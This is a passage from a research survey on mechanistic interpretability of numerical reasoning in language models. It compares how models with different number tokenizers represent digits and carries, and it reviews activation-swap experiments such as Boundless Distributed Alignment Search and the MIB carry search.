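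That contrast suggests the later layers depend on the kind of number tokens they were trained with. But the method may have to build the embedding for a token like 347 partly from words unrelated to numbers. A poor embedding could make the answer wrong even if the circuit that uses it would work with a good one. The experiment measured only accuracy, as did the distillation test in *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*.

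### One number, two ways of cutting it

A third design keeps the model fixed and changes only how the prompt is split into tokens. Zheng and colleagues nearly doubled Llama 3.1's accuracy this way, but they did not examine the model's internal representations. Busigin and Pinter (2026) did, for words rather than numbers, in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, such as "poor", and split them into two. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the split word and the whole word near the end of the network. The similarity was 0.91 for po|or, so the model had largely rebuilt the word, but only 0.48 for err|or.

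They then replaced activations in the failed case with those from the successful one. In pairs that share the last piece, like these two, replacing the attention output in the second layer moved the vector 53% of the way to the other word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as fo|lder and fo|od, the same replacement moved it 1% of the way, but replacing the feed-forward output in that layer moved it 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines that information with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in twelve models from eight families.

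Other work on words supports the same conclusion. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), models that received text one character at a time rebuilt many of the usual word tokens in their internal vectors. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) provides a measure for such tests. It scales the vectors for two ways of splitting a word to length 1 and takes the distance between them, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and √2 if they are perpendicular.

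The same experiments would work on numbers in Llama 3, which has tokens for 347, 3, 47 and 9. If Llama 3 assembles numbers as Llama 2 assembles words, replacing the attention output for 9|47 with that for 3|47 should make the model treat 947 as 347. Gemma has no token for 347, so testing it on three-digit chunks would require further training. Changing the prompt's tokens also can't test Baeumel and colleagues' claim that output tokens matter most, because Llama 3 would probably still write 578 as one token.

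### Where to look for the tens digit in 347 + 231

Even with two suitable models, a researcher has to decide which vectors to compare. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one set of features for four model families by matching positions where all four tokenizers have covered the same text. This almost always works, but of the 168 stretches where some model needed at least eight tokens to reach the next match, 136 were runs of digits. Gemma and Qwen split 347 into single digits, so they have vectors after the 3 and after the 4, while Llama 3 reads 347 as one token and has no vectors to match them.

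The answer raises a further problem, because the models compute its digits at different times. For 347 + 231 = 578, each quantity is needed at these points:

| Quantity | Three-digit model | Single-digit model |
|---|---|---|
| hundreds digit of the sum, 5 | equals sign, first pass | equals sign, first pass |
| carry into the hundreds, 0 | equals sign, first pass | equals sign, first pass |
| tens digit of the sum, 7 | equals sign, first pass | the written 5, second pass |
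| units digit of the sum, 8 | equals sign, first pass | the written 7, third pass |

Suppose a researcher has found the part of the vector that holds the tens digit in a three-digit model. To test it, they can replace only that part, at the equals sign, with the same part from a second problem, 412 + 183 = 595. The model's answer to the first problem should change from 578 to 598. Replacing the whole vector should instead give 595.

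In a single-digit model, a failed swap at the equals sign would show only that the tens digit isn't there yet. The researcher has to append the 5 to both prompts and swap at that position, in the second pass. The next digit should then change from 7 to 9. But swapping the whole vector would also produce a 9, because the model writes only the tens digit at this point. That result would be as trivial as changing Gemma 2 9B's hundreds digit by replacing nearly all of its neurons.

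The researcher can also apply the same swap at the equals sign, with 412 + 383 = 795 as the second problem. If the first digit of the answer changes from 5 to 7, the part they found holds whichever digit the model writes next, and the model has no separate place for the tens digit. If the first digit stays at 5 but the second becomes 9, the model computes the tens digit before writing the first digit and uses it later. This second outcome is possible because probes could partly read the tens digit at the equals sign in Gemma and Mistral.

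### Searching every position

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) ran such a search in Alpaca 7B, a version of Llama 1 that follows instructions and reads each digit of a number as a separate token. The researchers instructed the model to answer yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, then gave it a price such as 3.50. They suspected that the model checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

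Their method, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, looks for a hypothesized quantity anywhere in a vector, even if it is spread over many neurons. It learns a rotation R and a mask m. If h₁ is the vector from one prompt and h₂ the vector from another, it replaces h₁ with

R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh₁ + m ∘ Rh₂],

where ∘ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If the rotated vectors are (2, 5, 1) and (7, 3, 4) and the mask is (1, 0, 0), the result before rotating back is (7, 5, 1). Training adjusts R and m until the model's answers after the swap match those the hypothesis predicts.

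The researchers searched seven layers at every position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. For the lower limit, the best swap gave the predicted answer 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random rotation. A rival hypothesis, that the model measures the price's distance from the middle of the range, reached 70%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. The results were best around layer 10, a token or two after the price. They got worse over the next four tokens and improved again at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. A search at a few hand-picked positions could easily have missed this pattern.

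The swaps also worked with price limits not used in the search. This check matters because a method this flexible can succeed by chance. In a network with random weights, the search scored up to 69%, slightly better than always predicting the more common answer, but its score fell to 0% on new kinds of prompt.

The Alpaca result shows that researchers can find a numerical quantity in a model that tokenizes each digit separately, if they search widely enough. But Alpaca answered with one token, "Yes" or "No", so the experiment didn't have to follow a quantity from one forward pass to the next.

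### The carry in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2

The carry into the leading digit allows a fairer comparison, since both kinds of model need it at the equals sign. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) searched for this carry in sums of two-digit numbers as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of studying model internals. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 = 42 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer to 32. They searched every layer at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second operand.

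The best swap gave the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They think the tokenizer probably explains the difference, because only Llama reads a two-digit number as one token, but Llama is also four times as large. The delay that affects later digits can't explain Gemma's result, because for sums below 100 its first output token is the tens digit, which depends on the carry. The test used only problems the models answered correctly, so Gemma must have taken the carry into account somehow. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that neither model represents the carry separately, or that the carry has a form their methods can't detect. The graded carry signal in Qwen3-4B would be one such form if Gemma has it too.

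Later searches have not settled this. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a more flexible transformation raised the best score for finding a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 64% to 79%. The best score for finding the carry stayed at 65%, and no one submitted a new result for Gemma. Dalton searched for carries in two versions of Olmo 3 7B, where probes could read them well, but the swaps changed the intended digit in 1 of 64 test pairs for one version and 9 of 64 for the other. The searches have had so little success in any model that there is no established carry mechanism to test on another tokenizer.

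### Which findings transfer

Many findings remain untested on other tokenizers because researchers choose models in which numbers are easy to study. *MIB* leaves Gemma and Qwen out of its search for arithmetic circuits because they split numbers into digits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studies arithmetic only in Llama 3.1 for a similar reason. It also excludes GPT-2, even though GPT-2 has tokens for most numbers below 1000.

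A finding can also hold across input formats without having been tested on a second tokenizer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that sums written as symbols, word problems and code share a core of neurons that follow simple rules. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), copying these neurons' activations from a successful run in one format corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions in another when the operands were the same. All three models in that work belonged to the Llama 3 family.

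The table sorts the main findings by whether they hold across tokenizers. The last column lists the comparisons in which little besides the tokenizer changed. In rows without such a comparison, differences between the models may have other causes.

| Finding | Status | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A number's decimal digits are readable at its last token | observed in Llama 3 and Mistral | none |
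| A number's rough size is readable | observed in single-digit and multi-digit models | none |
| Number embeddings encode remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 | observed with irregular and three-digit tokens, untested with single digits | none |
| Training on addition alone produces such embeddings | altered: reliable when numbers fill several tokens, not when they fill one | *Convergent Evolution* |
| All digits of the answer are readable before the model writes it | altered: the later digits are harder or impossible to read in single-digit models | Baeumel and colleagues, in small models |
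| Carries from beyond the current token cause errors | observed, but at different places in the number | none |
| Each digit position has its own group of neurons | altered: one group dominates in Gemma 2 9B | none |
| Attention gathers the operands and later feed-forward blocks compute the answer | observed in Llama 1 for one-digit operands, untested there for longer ones | none |
| Many neurons each follow a simple rule | untested with single digits | none |
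| Numbers lie on a helix, and the model adds them like clock positions | untested in pretrained single-digit models | none |
| One pathway estimates the sum and another finds its last digit | untested with single digits | none |
| A separate part of the vector holds the carry | untested: no clear result in either kind of model | none |
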